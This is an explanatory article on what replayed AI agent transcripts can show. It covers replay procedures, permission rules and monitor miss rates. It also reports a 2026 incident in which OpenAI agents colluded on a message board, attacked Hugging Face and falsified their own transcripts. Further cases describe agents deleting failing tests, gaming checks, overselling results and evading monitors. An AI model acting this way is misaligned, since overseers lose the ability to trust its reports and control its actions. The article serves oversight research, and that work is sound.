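# What replayed agent transcripts can and cannot tell us about model behavior

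## What is recorded when an agent runs, and what runs again in a replay?

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that carries out actions specified in the model's outputs, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Each run leaves a transcript, which records the instructions, the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results in order. Engineers keep transcripts to find out why a run went wrong and to check that a fix works. They often do this by replaying a transcript, which means running part of the recorded episode again.

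In some replays the model generates new text, while in others it generates nothing and the surrounding software processes outputs that the model produced days or months earlier. The second kind of replay cannot provide new evidence about what the model would do.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot delete a file or run a test by itself. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, ordinary code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The program around the model is called the harness. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) defines the harness as what decides which model calls take place, what each one receives, and what happens to the output. The harness usually enforces permissions as well.

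Bolin (2026) gives a first-hand account of the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles an input from general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the agent's permissions, the current working directory and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory. The harness runs any tool call, appends the call and its output to the input, and sends the longer input back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call, which can take hundreds of passes. The mechanics can be very simple. In the version Simon Willison describes, the model writes a function call between two agreed tags and the harness extracts it from the text, probably with a search pattern.

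Anthropic's guide to its agent software describes a short run in which a user asks the model to fix some failing tests. The model first requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and requests another test run. All three tests pass, and the model writes a closing message saying so.

Codex sends the whole history with every request, so the server does not have to store the conversation between calls. An engineer can therefore cut a recorded run off partway through, give a model the history up to that point, called the prefix, and have it continue.

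The transcript does not always match the model's input. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the run may not survive. Codex also stores the model's reasoning as a readable summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can open but the user cannot. The harness also writes some entries in the history itself. For example, if a permission rule blocks a tool call, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result.

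### Notation

At step t, the model receives the history h_t and outputs an action a_t, and a result o_t comes back. The first history, h_1, contains only the instructions and the task. Each later history is the previous one followed by the latest action and its result. Given a history h, the model assigns a probability π(a | h) to every possible action a, and a_t is sampled from this distribution at h_t. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same convention in their survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, but also include training rewards in the history. They note that for a language model, an action consists mostly of text.

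*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) splits π into three steps: a function φ turns the history into a string, the model generates text from that string, and a parser ψ extracts an action from the text. π(a | h) is then the probability that ψ extracts action a from the text the model generates from φ(h). Both φ and ψ belong to the harness, so an engineer can shift the action probabilities by reformatting the history, without changing the model's weights. Two histories that carry the same information can also lead to different action distributions if their wording differs.

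The probability of a complete run is a product in which the model and its surroundings alternate:

π(a_1 | h_1) · E(o_1 | h_1, a_1) · π(a_2 | h_2) · E(o_2 | h_2, a_2) · …

Here E is the probability that the tools return a given result. Designing a replay means choosing which of these factors to sample again and which to replace with a stored value.

A replay can reuse only what the recorder kept. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes an execution τ from its record R = C(τ), where C stands for whatever the recorder captures. If C keeps tool names but drops their arguments, the record may show that an agent deleted a file but not which one.

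### A deleted test

We use one invented example throughout. A company asks a coding agent to fix a bug. For eleven steps the agent reads files, edits the source and runs tests. The result of step 11, o_11, is a test report with one failure. At step 12 the model outputs a_12, a command that deletes the failing test, and the harness runs it. The agent then runs the remaining tests, which pass, and reports success, although the bug is still there.

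Real agents have done much the same. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) analyzed 300 consecutive reports from a system of agents that wrote and repaired interface tests for a business web application. One navigation scenario kept failing until the agent, on its seventh retry, removed the test case. The final report had the status "COMPLETED" and a 100% pass rate for the remaining scenarios. In another suite, the agent replaced a check that a value equals 5 with one that nearly any value passes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a benchmark for this behavior. Its tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass them only by breaking the specification.

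The company wants to know whether its agent tends to do this, which is a question about a disposition, meaning how likely the model is to take each possible action in situations of a given kind. Let A be the set of outputs that remove a failing test without fixing the bug, and let K be a collection of histories in which an agent faces a failing test and can delete it. The disposition to remove tests is the average of π(A | h) over the histories in K. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) uses the word propensity for a closely related idea, a systematic tendency to produce particular behaviors. The paper objects to the usual practice of reducing a propensity to one rate, partly because the rate depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark. The average over K has the same problem, so a figure for a disposition means little unless its author says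 what is in K.

The transcript records one action taken after one history. Very different distributions over actions could have produced it. If the agent deleted failing tests, for example, it might do so almost every time from that history, or only once in a thousand runs. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper on alignment, makes the general point that outputs under sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions that produced them.

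### Five procedures

An engineer who has this transcript can run at least five different things, and all of them have some claim to the word "replay".

| Procedure | Fixed (from the record) | Live | Where a_12 comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Every model output and every tool result | Only the harness code between them | The record |
| Cut-point replay | Every component outside the chosen live set | The chosen components, often a tool or a permission check, sometimes the model | The record, unless the engineer makes that model call live |
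| Resampling from a prefix | The history h_12 | The same model at step 12, usually many times over | New samples from π |
| A different model on the prefix | The history h_12 | Another model at step 12 | New samples from that model's own distribution |
| Live rerun | The task and, ideally, the starting state | Model, harness and tools, from step 1 | A new sample from π, at a new history that may contain no failing test |

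For the deleted test, a full replay shows whether the harness still handles the recorded outputs and results as it did before, for instance whether it logs the deletion. A cut-point replay that serves the deletion command from the record and runs a new permission rule live shows whether the rule stops that command. Resampling from h_12 shows how often this model deletes the test given exactly this history. Running a different model on h_12 shows how often that model would delete the test given the same eleven steps. Enough live reruns show how often the agent deletes a test when it does the whole task again.

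If the harness reads a_t from the record, it never calls π. A thousand full replays of the example would therefore produce a thousand deletions, even if the company had since retrained the model or switched it off.

Replaying recorded outputs cannot show how a model would respond to a changed input. Suppose the company adds an instruction, "never delete a test", and replays the run with the recorded outputs. The harness adds the instruction to the input but still serves the recorded a_12, so the deletion happens again. This is not evidence that the instruction fails, because no model received it. If a live permission rule blocks the deletion instead, the recorded report of success in the next step no longer matches what happened in the replay. Only a live model call could show what the agent would do after a refusal.

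Resampling a_12 or generating it with a different model requires little more than text. Continuing past a_12 requires a working copy of the repository as it was at step 12, because the next command has to run on it. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a paper on training agents, rebuilds the files and the conversation together by sending the saved outputs through the same parser and tools again. The current model then takes over.

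Swapping the model may also mean changing the instructions. According to Bolin, Codex ships with instructions specific to each model, so an engineer who runs a new model on an old Codex prefix has to decide whether to keep the old instructions or use the new model's. A model from another company, at least, also could not read the encrypted reasoning.

The literature has no standard terms for these procedures. The names "full replay" and "cut-point replay" come from Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, a tool for turning recorded failures into software tests. *PACE* (2026), which describes a security layer for agents, uses "replay" for a procedure that takes the model's generations as stored inputs, and "live replay" for a separate mode that calls the model again. Khatchadourian uses "replay" to mean a repeated execution in which the model generates afresh each time. OpenAI's *Predicting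 model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses "replaying previous conversations" to mean removing an old model's response and having a new model write another. A statement that some behavior "reproduced on replay" can therefore mean that the model generated the behavior again, or only that a program reread the stored output.

### On-policy and off-policy text

Reinforcement learning researchers call π the policy, which is the source of two terms often used in discussing replayed transcripts. Text is on-policy for a model if the model would plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applies the terms to edits of a model's written reasoning. A sentence counts as off-policy if a researcher wrote it by hand, or if the same model wrote it in another context.

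Evaluators can misjudge a model when they score responses that it did not generate for the evaluation. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) bounds this error. Let P be the distribution of the model's own responses, Q the distribution behind a fixed set of responses, and L_max the largest possible loss on any one response. The risk measured on the fixed set differs from the risk of the model's own behavior by at most 2 · L_max · TV(P, Q), where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

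A full replay is an extreme case of a fixed set. At step 12, its Q assigns probability 1 to the recorded action, so the distance is 1 − π(a_12 | h_12). If the recorded action is deleting the test, and the model would do this in 5% of samples (counting every way of deleting it as one action), the distance is 0.95 and the bound allows almost any error. The transcript alone isn't enough to tell whether the model would delete the test in 5% of samples or 95%.

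When a different model runs on the prefix, its new response is on-policy but the eleven steps before it are not, as *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) notes about its own use of stored prefixes. That paper and *SAPD* (2026) both use recorded prefixes to train agents. In *SAPD*, a recorded interaction with two actions supplies a prefix that ends just before the second one. The model in training generates its own second action several times, and none of these actions is executed. Such methods leave out the histories the new model would have reached by itself. The new model might have fixed the bug at step 4 and never met the failing test, or broken several other tests on the way. Its deletion rate at h_12 measures how often it deletes tests after this prefix, but not how often it would do so in real use.

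The inherited steps can also influence the response. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for tool use in conversation, tests each turn with the correct earlier turns in place. *CONFETTI* acknowledges as a limitation that this may inflate scores on later turns, because the model can pick up the style of the correct answers and the order of the tool calls from its context. Similarly, a careless model that takes over at step 12 might look better than it is because another model took the first eleven steps carefully.

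There is some direct evidence that models process their own text differently from text written by other models. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how spread out Llama-3.1-70B's next-word predictions were as it read answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and from four other chat models. The version trained for conversation made markedly more concentrated predictions when reading its own answers, while the base version, which lacked that training, showed almost no difference. A shift in predictions need not change which action an agent takes, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will treat eleven steps from another source as its own.

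## Which safety claims can a full or cut-point replay support?

Suppose the company whose agent deleted a test writes a permission rule that refuses any command that deletes a test file. It could check the rule by giving the agent the same task again, but the agent might fix the bug this time and never trigger the rule. If the agent deletes the test in one run out of a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 live reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion.

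An agent's runs can differ even when the task is easy. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) ran two small synthetic tasks 100 times each on two open-weight models. Depending on the task and model, between 42% and 91% of runs exactly matched the most common trace, although many of the differences were only in how the model worded its plan. In one of Khatchadourian's setups, the agent reached the same decision in every trial for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order every time for only 26%.

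A replay avoids this problem by supplying the recorded deletion command. Chronicle, a tool by Chawla and Koul, is a working example and the source of the terms "full replay" and "cut-point replay."

### How Chronicle records and replays a run

A developer first marks the agent's boundaries, the points where it calls a model, calls a tool or decides which step to run next. A rerun could go differently at any of these points. Each time the agent crosses a boundary, Chronicle removes secrets and stores the input, the output and details such as the model version. It labels each crossing by name and count, so three calls to a boundary named "agent" become agent[1], agent[2] and agent[3].

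The engineer chooses which crossings run live in a replay, on the current version of the code. Chronicle stubs the rest by returning their recorded outputs without running the code behind them. A full replay stubs every crossing.

The new code may make calls that the old code did not. Chronicle gives the kth crossing of a stubbed boundary the kth recorded output, so if the record holds three calls and the new code makes a fourth, it has nothing to return and stops the replay with an error. It also raises an error if the new code makes fewer calls than the old code did. Chawla and Koul treat such an error as a sign that the team should record the incident again. Stopping is sensible for a regression test (which checks whether a code change has brought back an old fault), because a made-up result could let faulty code pass.

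The check counts calls separately for each name, so it misses a change in the order of two differently named calls. If a developer forgets to mark a call whose result can vary, that call runs live without warning. A stub can also be wrong when the original output depended on something outside the recorded input, such as a clock or a database.

### Six recorded failures

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six small agents, each of which calls a model, then a tool, then a model again. In each recording the tool does something harmful. One agent uses the order number as the refund amount, another emails too many people, and a third removes a production file. *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, a conference talk by Chawla and Koul (2026), describes a fourth case. A user asks to sell $1,000 of stock, and the model puts 1000 in the field for the number of shares. At $190 a share,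 the agent sells $190,000 of stock, and the broker's software reports success.

Each incident comes with a repaired tool with a guard, such as a cap on trade size. The test stubs the first model call so that the tool receives the original bad order, then runs the tool and the second model call live. It passes if the guard blocks the order. In all six cases, the test failed on the original code, passed on the repaired code, and still passed after harmless edits. A baseline that stubbed every boundary failed on all three versions because it returned the recorded unsafe result without running the repaired tool.

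Full replay made no model calls and gave identical results over 20 repetitions. Deterministic code simulates the benchmark's "models", so the repetitions show that the replay machinery is stable but do not test it on recordings from a real model provider. The same people wrote the incidents, guards and tests together, so the perfect score does not show how often such tests would find faults elsewhere.

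Their mutation study gives more evidence about coverage. They made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and counted how many changed the test's verdict. The tests caught 51. None of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through, and 31 of them affected only details that the tests did not check. These recordings could not catch the remaining 110, either because the recorded input never reached the changed code or because the guard still made the same decision on that input. For example, a test built from a 1,000-share order cannot reveal that a cap is slightly wrong at its threshold.

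### Why replay is worth having

One full replay of all six incidents took 3.5 milliseconds and cost nothing in model fees, so a team can replay its recorded incidents every time someone changes the code. Engineers already use this technique in ordinary work. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a similar feature that saves an agent's exchanges with an AI provider to a file and replays them without contacting the provider.

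Repeatability makes a failed test easier to interpret. When a test with a live model fails, the engineer has to work out whether the code broke or the model did something different. A replay fixes the model's outputs, so the cause is much more likely to be in the code. A full replay also won't cause outside side effects, such as a second email or refund, as long as the developer has marked every call that could cause them.

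A fixed permission rule that refuses a command will refuse the same command in the same state whichever model produced it, so the result still holds if the company retrains its model or buys a different one. An estimate of how often one model deletes tests would be out of date after either change.

### Testing a rule on the recorded deletion

In the running example, suppose the permission rule is part of the tool that runs commands. The company stubs the first eleven steps and serves the recorded a_12, the command that deletes the failing test. It runs the tool live at step 12, then checks that the tool returned a refusal and that the test file still exists. The live tool needs a disposable copy of the repository, because a faulty rule would let the deletion go through. The company should also confirm that the old code fails the same test, and pass the agent's eleven earlier commands through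 the new rule to check that it allows ordinary work.

If the test passes, the company knows that the rule refuses this command. The agent could also have removed the test through version control, emptied the file, or marked the test to be skipped. An engineer can write these commands by hand and feed them to the tool, again without a model. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) did something like this in *Permission Denied*. Before each run, automatic probes tried to get around every restriction in their experiments, for instance by starting a shell inside another shell.

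Handwritten variants cover only what the engineer thinks of. Zhong and colleagues found that making test files read-only stopped agents from changing them, but some agents still cheated in other ways, such as writing code that recognized the specific test and returned the expected answer, or redefining the equality operator so that every comparison succeeded. On one set of tasks, Claude models modified tests in more than 79% of the cases where they cheated, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods in more than 14% of theirs. Protecting test files would therefore prevent much more of the observed cheating for some models than for others.

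The test also depends on how well the replay restores the original situation. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents, and re-executed the recorded code without calling a model. They counted a replay as faithful if its printed outputs, database changes and test results matched the original. With the original settings restored, 42 replays were faithful. Resetting the random number generator before each step raised this to 68, mostly because login tokens then had the same printed expiry times.

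One run passed all these checks under both procedures, but the two reconstructions still differed. When Liu and Lu added a short program that logged the agent out and then tried an earlier login token, the token worked in one reconstruction and was rejected in the other. For the company, the claim that the rule blocks this command is reliable only if the replay restores everything the rule depends on, such as the user's permissions at the time.

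### Sorting the claims

The following claims all assume that nobody has falsified the record.

| Claim | Does replay support it? | Condition or gap |
|---|---|---|
| "The harness handles the recorded outputs as it did before" | Yes | Covers only code that the recorded outputs reach |
| "This tool call would now be refused" | Yes | The replay must restore any state the rule consults |
| "This monitor flags this transcript" | Yes | If the monitor is a model, its verdict may vary between runs |
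| "This monitor will catch 90% of future misbehavior" | Only with a further assumption | Future misbehavior must resemble the recorded kind |
| "The repaired system is safe" | Only for the recorded sequence | After a refusal, a live model may try something else |
| "The model will not attempt this" | No | The recorded outputs are fixed, so the replay gives the model no choice to make |

### Running a new monitor on old transcripts

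A monitor is a program, often a language model, that reads an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. Running a new monitor on old transcripts is a natural use of replay. The monitor only reads until it intervenes, so up to that point the recorded run is exactly what it would have read at the time.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of this kind. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier decides whether to block risky actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user authorized.

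The 52 real cases are the most relevant but the weakest statistically. A 17% miss rate is nine missed actions, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate between roughly 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a classifier to detect, the true miss rate is higher. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the classifier, which could make the measured rate too low.

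A monitor's catch rate on past misbehavior is a reliable forecast of its future catch rate only if past and future misbehavior have similar distributions. Let c(x) be the probability that the monitor flags a transcript x that contains misbehavior. The measured catch rate is the average of c over the distribution of past misbehavior, R, and the future catch rate is the average of c over the distribution of future misbehavior, F. The two rates differ by at most the total variation distance TV(R, F).

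The new permission rule could change the mix of cheating methods. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of test deletions but only 40% of cases where the agent writes code to recognize the test. If past cheating was 90% deletions and 10% test recognition, the monitor catches 89.5% of it overall. If the rule stops most deletions and the mix reverses, the overall catch rate falls to 45.5%, even though the monitor's catch rate for each method is unchanged.

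A monitor's miss rate can differ greatly between kinds of misbehavior. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model to detect safety and permission violations in code. Its miss rate on new examples of these violations fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on code that exploited loopholes in the assigned task, a category that would include deleting a failing test, rose to 86%. Detection rates also vary with the setting. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on short programming problems, but only 42–65% on tasks in larger codebases.

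Old transcripts are still a good way to compare two versions of a monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding transcripts. Anthropic improved the monitor using some of the attacks, and Apollo retested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the unseen attacks are good evidence that the new version is better at catching attacks of this kind. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find the monitor's weaknesses.

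A fair test must also give the monitor only the information available at the time. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compared two tasks on the same recorded runs of agents that made honest mistakes. In the first, a model saw a whole run, was told it had failed, and proposed one replacement action. In the second, a model saw the run step by step and could replace one irreversible action before it happened. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at the first task and the weakest of five models at the second, where it scored 14.5 points lower on the same runs. The scores measured how much the replacement action improved the agent's success rate, so they do not directly measure detection. Even so, a company testing whether a monitor would have stopped the deletion should show it only h_12 and the pending command, not the later false report of success.

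### What happens after a refusal

Once the new rule blocks the deletion, the rest of the recording no longer applies. A live agent might fix the bug, ask the user for help, or look for another way to make the test pass.

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly a recording stops being valid when a different model takes over partway through a run. The experiment used two small models on real software bugs. When the other model took over at the 30% mark, its first action differed from the recorded one in 74–77% of cases, compared with 6–35% when the same model continued. After a swap, only 3–8% of the later recorded steps still matched what happened. A refusal is a smaller change than a new model, so these figures may not apply, but relying on the recorded steps after a refusal also assumes that the agent would have carried on as before.

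Agents that meet a restriction usually keep working. Davidovich and colleagues gave 12 coding agents command-line tasks under security restrictions that the agents discovered only when an operation failed. On tasks that remained solvable, the share of runs that failed by stopping early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% under the strictest policy. Runs that hit the network block averaged 10.5 denied operations. In two tasks the researchers studied closely with one agent, workarounds such as building software from source accounted for 97% of the added cost. A user would want most of this persistence, but it could also lead an agent that is not allowed to delete a test to write code that recognizes the test.

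Anthropic says that after the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer approach or asks the user. But in one of Anthropic's internal incidents, the agent's second attempt was worse than its first. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it.

Claude Code stops the model and hands control to a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. This limit is harness code, so an engineer can test it by replaying three dangerous commands in a row and checking that the session stops. Whether a live agent would reach the limit or find a harmful action that the classifier allows depends on the model.

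## How far can the record itself be trusted?

Anyone who replays a transcript assumes that the agent did what the transcript shows. In July 2026, an incident involving more than a thousand OpenAI agents gave investigators reason to doubt this, because some of the agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Ordinary transcripts also have unintended gaps. Even so, a careful reader can learn a good deal from them before replaying anything.

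### What reading can establish

In the running example, the test results alone would not show the deletion, but anyone who read the transcript would find it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, raises the same concern about benchmark scores in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. It explains that two models with similar pass rates can differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

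Reading many transcripts shows how often a behavior occurs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports the rates of two kinds of misbehavior by coding agents in 8,600 real sessions. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from agents used at Transluce, the AI research organization that ran the study. "Overselling" means making misleading or false statements about the work, and "monitor evasion" means weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. One case of overselling closely resembles the running example. An agent updating a set of tests removed one that was failing, noted this in its reasoning, and told the user that it had converted the tests.

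Claude Opus 5, a language model, graded each transcript against a written rubric. It marked a case as severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production.

| Severe behavior | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Zhang's summary gives a rate of around 2% for each behavior, but this holds only for SWE-chat. When both sources are combined, each rate is about 1.1%. The difference between the sources is far too large to be chance, and it could come from the users, the tasks or the models. Neither source gives a rate for coding agents in general. Zhang also warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

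Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is much less of a problem in real sessions because the agents were doing actual work for users.

### What Transluce's grader could miss

Suppose a behavior really occurs in a share p of sessions. If the grader flags a share s of those sessions and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share it flags in total is

s · p + f · (1 − p)

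When p is small, even a low f can distort the result. If f were 1%, false alarms would make up about half of the 1.9% that the grader flagged for monitor evasion in SWE-chat. The grader flagged almost none of Transluce's own sessions, so it can't have raised many false alarms there. This suggests that f is much lower than 1%, although SWE-chat sessions may be harder to grade.

There is less evidence about what share of severe cases the grader catches. While developing the rubrics, the team spot-checked cases that the grader had flagged as severe and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against those verdicts. These checks could not find severe cases that the grader had missed, though the team also compared its results with a small set of hand-labeled transcripts. If the grader caught 80% of severe monitor evasion and raised no false alarms, the true rate in SWE-chat would be about 2.4%.

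Some misconduct would escape even a grader that applied its rubric perfectly. The overselling rubric, printed in full in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, requires the grader to compare each of the agent's claims with the tool outputs, logs and reasoning in the transcript. The grader would catch an agent that reports passing tests without running any, because the transcript contains no test run. But the rubric calls for caution about claims that the transcript neither confirms nor contradicts, if nobody expected the agent to check them. A false claim about something the transcript doesn't record could therefore pass.

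The severity label also depends on what the transcript shows the agent knew. The rubric does not treat an honest mistake as severe. If an agent misreports a test result and its reasoning is missing, the grader may be unable to tell a mistake from a deliberate lie. Invented results are easier to judge, because the rubric counts them as flagrant whether or not the reasoning shows intent.

### The Hugging Face investigation

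In the July incident, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string called the flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

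METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found during six days at OpenAI studying the agents. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the researchers had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents searched every transcript for specific behaviors, such as deceiving people or warning them, and the researchers then read selected passages themselves.

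The team also used the board to check whether it had all the relevant transcripts. It picked 100 messages at random and had an agent look for the action that wrote each one. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely or certain author for six more. METR concluded that the dataset covered nearly all of the agents involved, but only a little over 90% of their activity on the board.

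OpenAI had assembled an earlier dataset of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later estimated that it contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators did not learn that agents had falsified tool calls until their third visit, when they had the larger set. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification.

### What the agents wanted

The transcripts leave little doubt that many agents knew the attack was outside their task, because they wrote so in their reasoning. A search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

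The agents' motives are harder to establish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before the investigation, described their goal as stealing the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

Part of the evidence is a set of labels from an analysis agent, which read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tagged each one with every motive it found. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. At least 86 must have had both of the first two tags, so these counts cannot show which motive mattered more. When the analysis agent had to choose a primary motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of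 the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR cautions that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that the researchers had no time to check the labels closely.

The agents' situation is better evidence. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal. Such an agent would have more use for details of the scorer than for an answer key. This argument still relies on what the agents wrote about their beliefs. Resampling can help answer the separate question of whether written reasoning causes a model's actions.

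The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they obtained the flag. OpenAI had not turned on any such check, so they could have submitted the flag they had and received full marks. The transcripts can't show whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known this, because they record only what the agents did while holding the false belief. To find out, someone would have to run the agents again with the correct information.

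### Falsified transcripts

The same false belief gave the agents a reason to tamper with their transcripts. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls, in which the record of what the agent ran or what came back is false. That is about 7% of the roughly 1,300 they examined, so the figure in secondary reports is correct. It applies only to agents that had used the message board or shown signs of joining the intrusion, so it is weak evidence of how often agents falsify records in general.

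The true share in this group is probably somewhat higher, because GPT-5.6 Sol did the counting and the team found several cases it had missed.

All the falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to spot. It searched for subtler or more extensive ones and found none. METR acknowledges that a perfect falsification would leave nothing to find, but if any existed, its researchers would expect to see some intermediate attempts too. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a search by the same unreliable analysis agents.

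The reasoning in the transcripts may be more trustworthy than the tool calls. The agents did not seem to be trying to disguise their reasoning, and a search for such attempts found none. When they wrote about tampering, their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But an agent that expects to be graded by someone reading its transcript has a reason to falsify it, which is a risk for anyone who grades agents this way.

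A falsified record would also undermine the replays in the previous section. If the transcript showed a harmless command at step 12 instead of the deletion, the company would test its permission rule on the wrong command. A model resumed from a later point would be responding to events that never happened.

The best protection against later edits is a second record that the agent cannot change, such as a version control history on another machine. OpenAI's transcripts came from a separate logging system, so the transcripts stayed the same when agents edited the log files they could reach. A separate log can still store a result that was false when it arrived.

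### Why reading could not replace rerunning the models

According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that after a serious incident, outside investigators should be able to run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and permission to run classifiers over the training data to see, for instance, how often similar incidents happened during training. A deeper inquiry would include ablations, experiments that remove part of the training data to see how that affects the model's behavior.

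At OpenAI, the investigators had the transcripts and spoke with nine researchers. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances.

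More reading would not have answered that last question, because it concerns π(a | h), the probability that the model takes action a given history h, for histories that never occurred. A transcript records the model's actions only in histories that did.

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Their decisions were not independent, so they are weaker evidence than 533 separate trials would be. The agents read the same board, and some cited the others' participation as a reason to continue. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but that its task was impossible and "peers doing it." We therefore can't tell from the record how many would have joined if they had found the same credentials alone, or if the first agents on the board had objected. A researcher with access to the model could test both cases.

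The role of the impossible tasks is uncertain for a similar reason. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified vulnerability, and METR thinks this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. That is plausible, but the investigators analyzed only agents that used the board. With transcripts from the thousands of others, they could compare possible and impossible tasks. An experiment would be more convincing, because it could change only the task.

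### Gaps in honest records

Many transcripts contain less than the ones METR read. Codex users, for example, cannot read the model's full reasoning. Without the reasoning, the July transcripts would still have shown the attack, but much of the evidence about motives would be missing. Reasoning could also become less useful even where it is visible. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

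A transcript can also omit events that a reader needs to interpret it. In one of the sessions that Transluce used to illustrate its rubric, an agent had to ask a user sixteen questions about a product. The question tool was broken and returned an empty answer each time, but the agent recorded a specific decision by the user for every question. Up to that point, a reader could not have ruled out that the user had answered and the recorder had lost the text. The user then asked where the answers had come from, which showed that the user had not given them.

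In the OpenAI transcripts, some activity disappeared when the system reset an agent's container, the isolated environment in which its commands run. A reset also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. One agent later found its own messages on the board and said it did not remember sending them. Another had started a background script that posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended.

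The transcripts had no times for individual actions either, so it was hard to establish who had done what first. The team estimated the times from those that appeared in tool results. When it tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

Even a complete record can mislead if the reader counts the wrong thing. In *Precise Records, Unstable Meanings*, Bosch (2026) audited 41,495 transcript files from twelve weeks of one coding-agent system and found no validated way to treat a file as a session or a task. For instance, 87 files spanned more than eight hours, but only 41 did after Bosch removed the longest gap in each, so a file's time span can overstate how long an agent worked. An automatic detector had also flagged as anomalous about 65% of the turns it scored, but nobody had independently labeled those turns, so the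 figure is not a failure rate.

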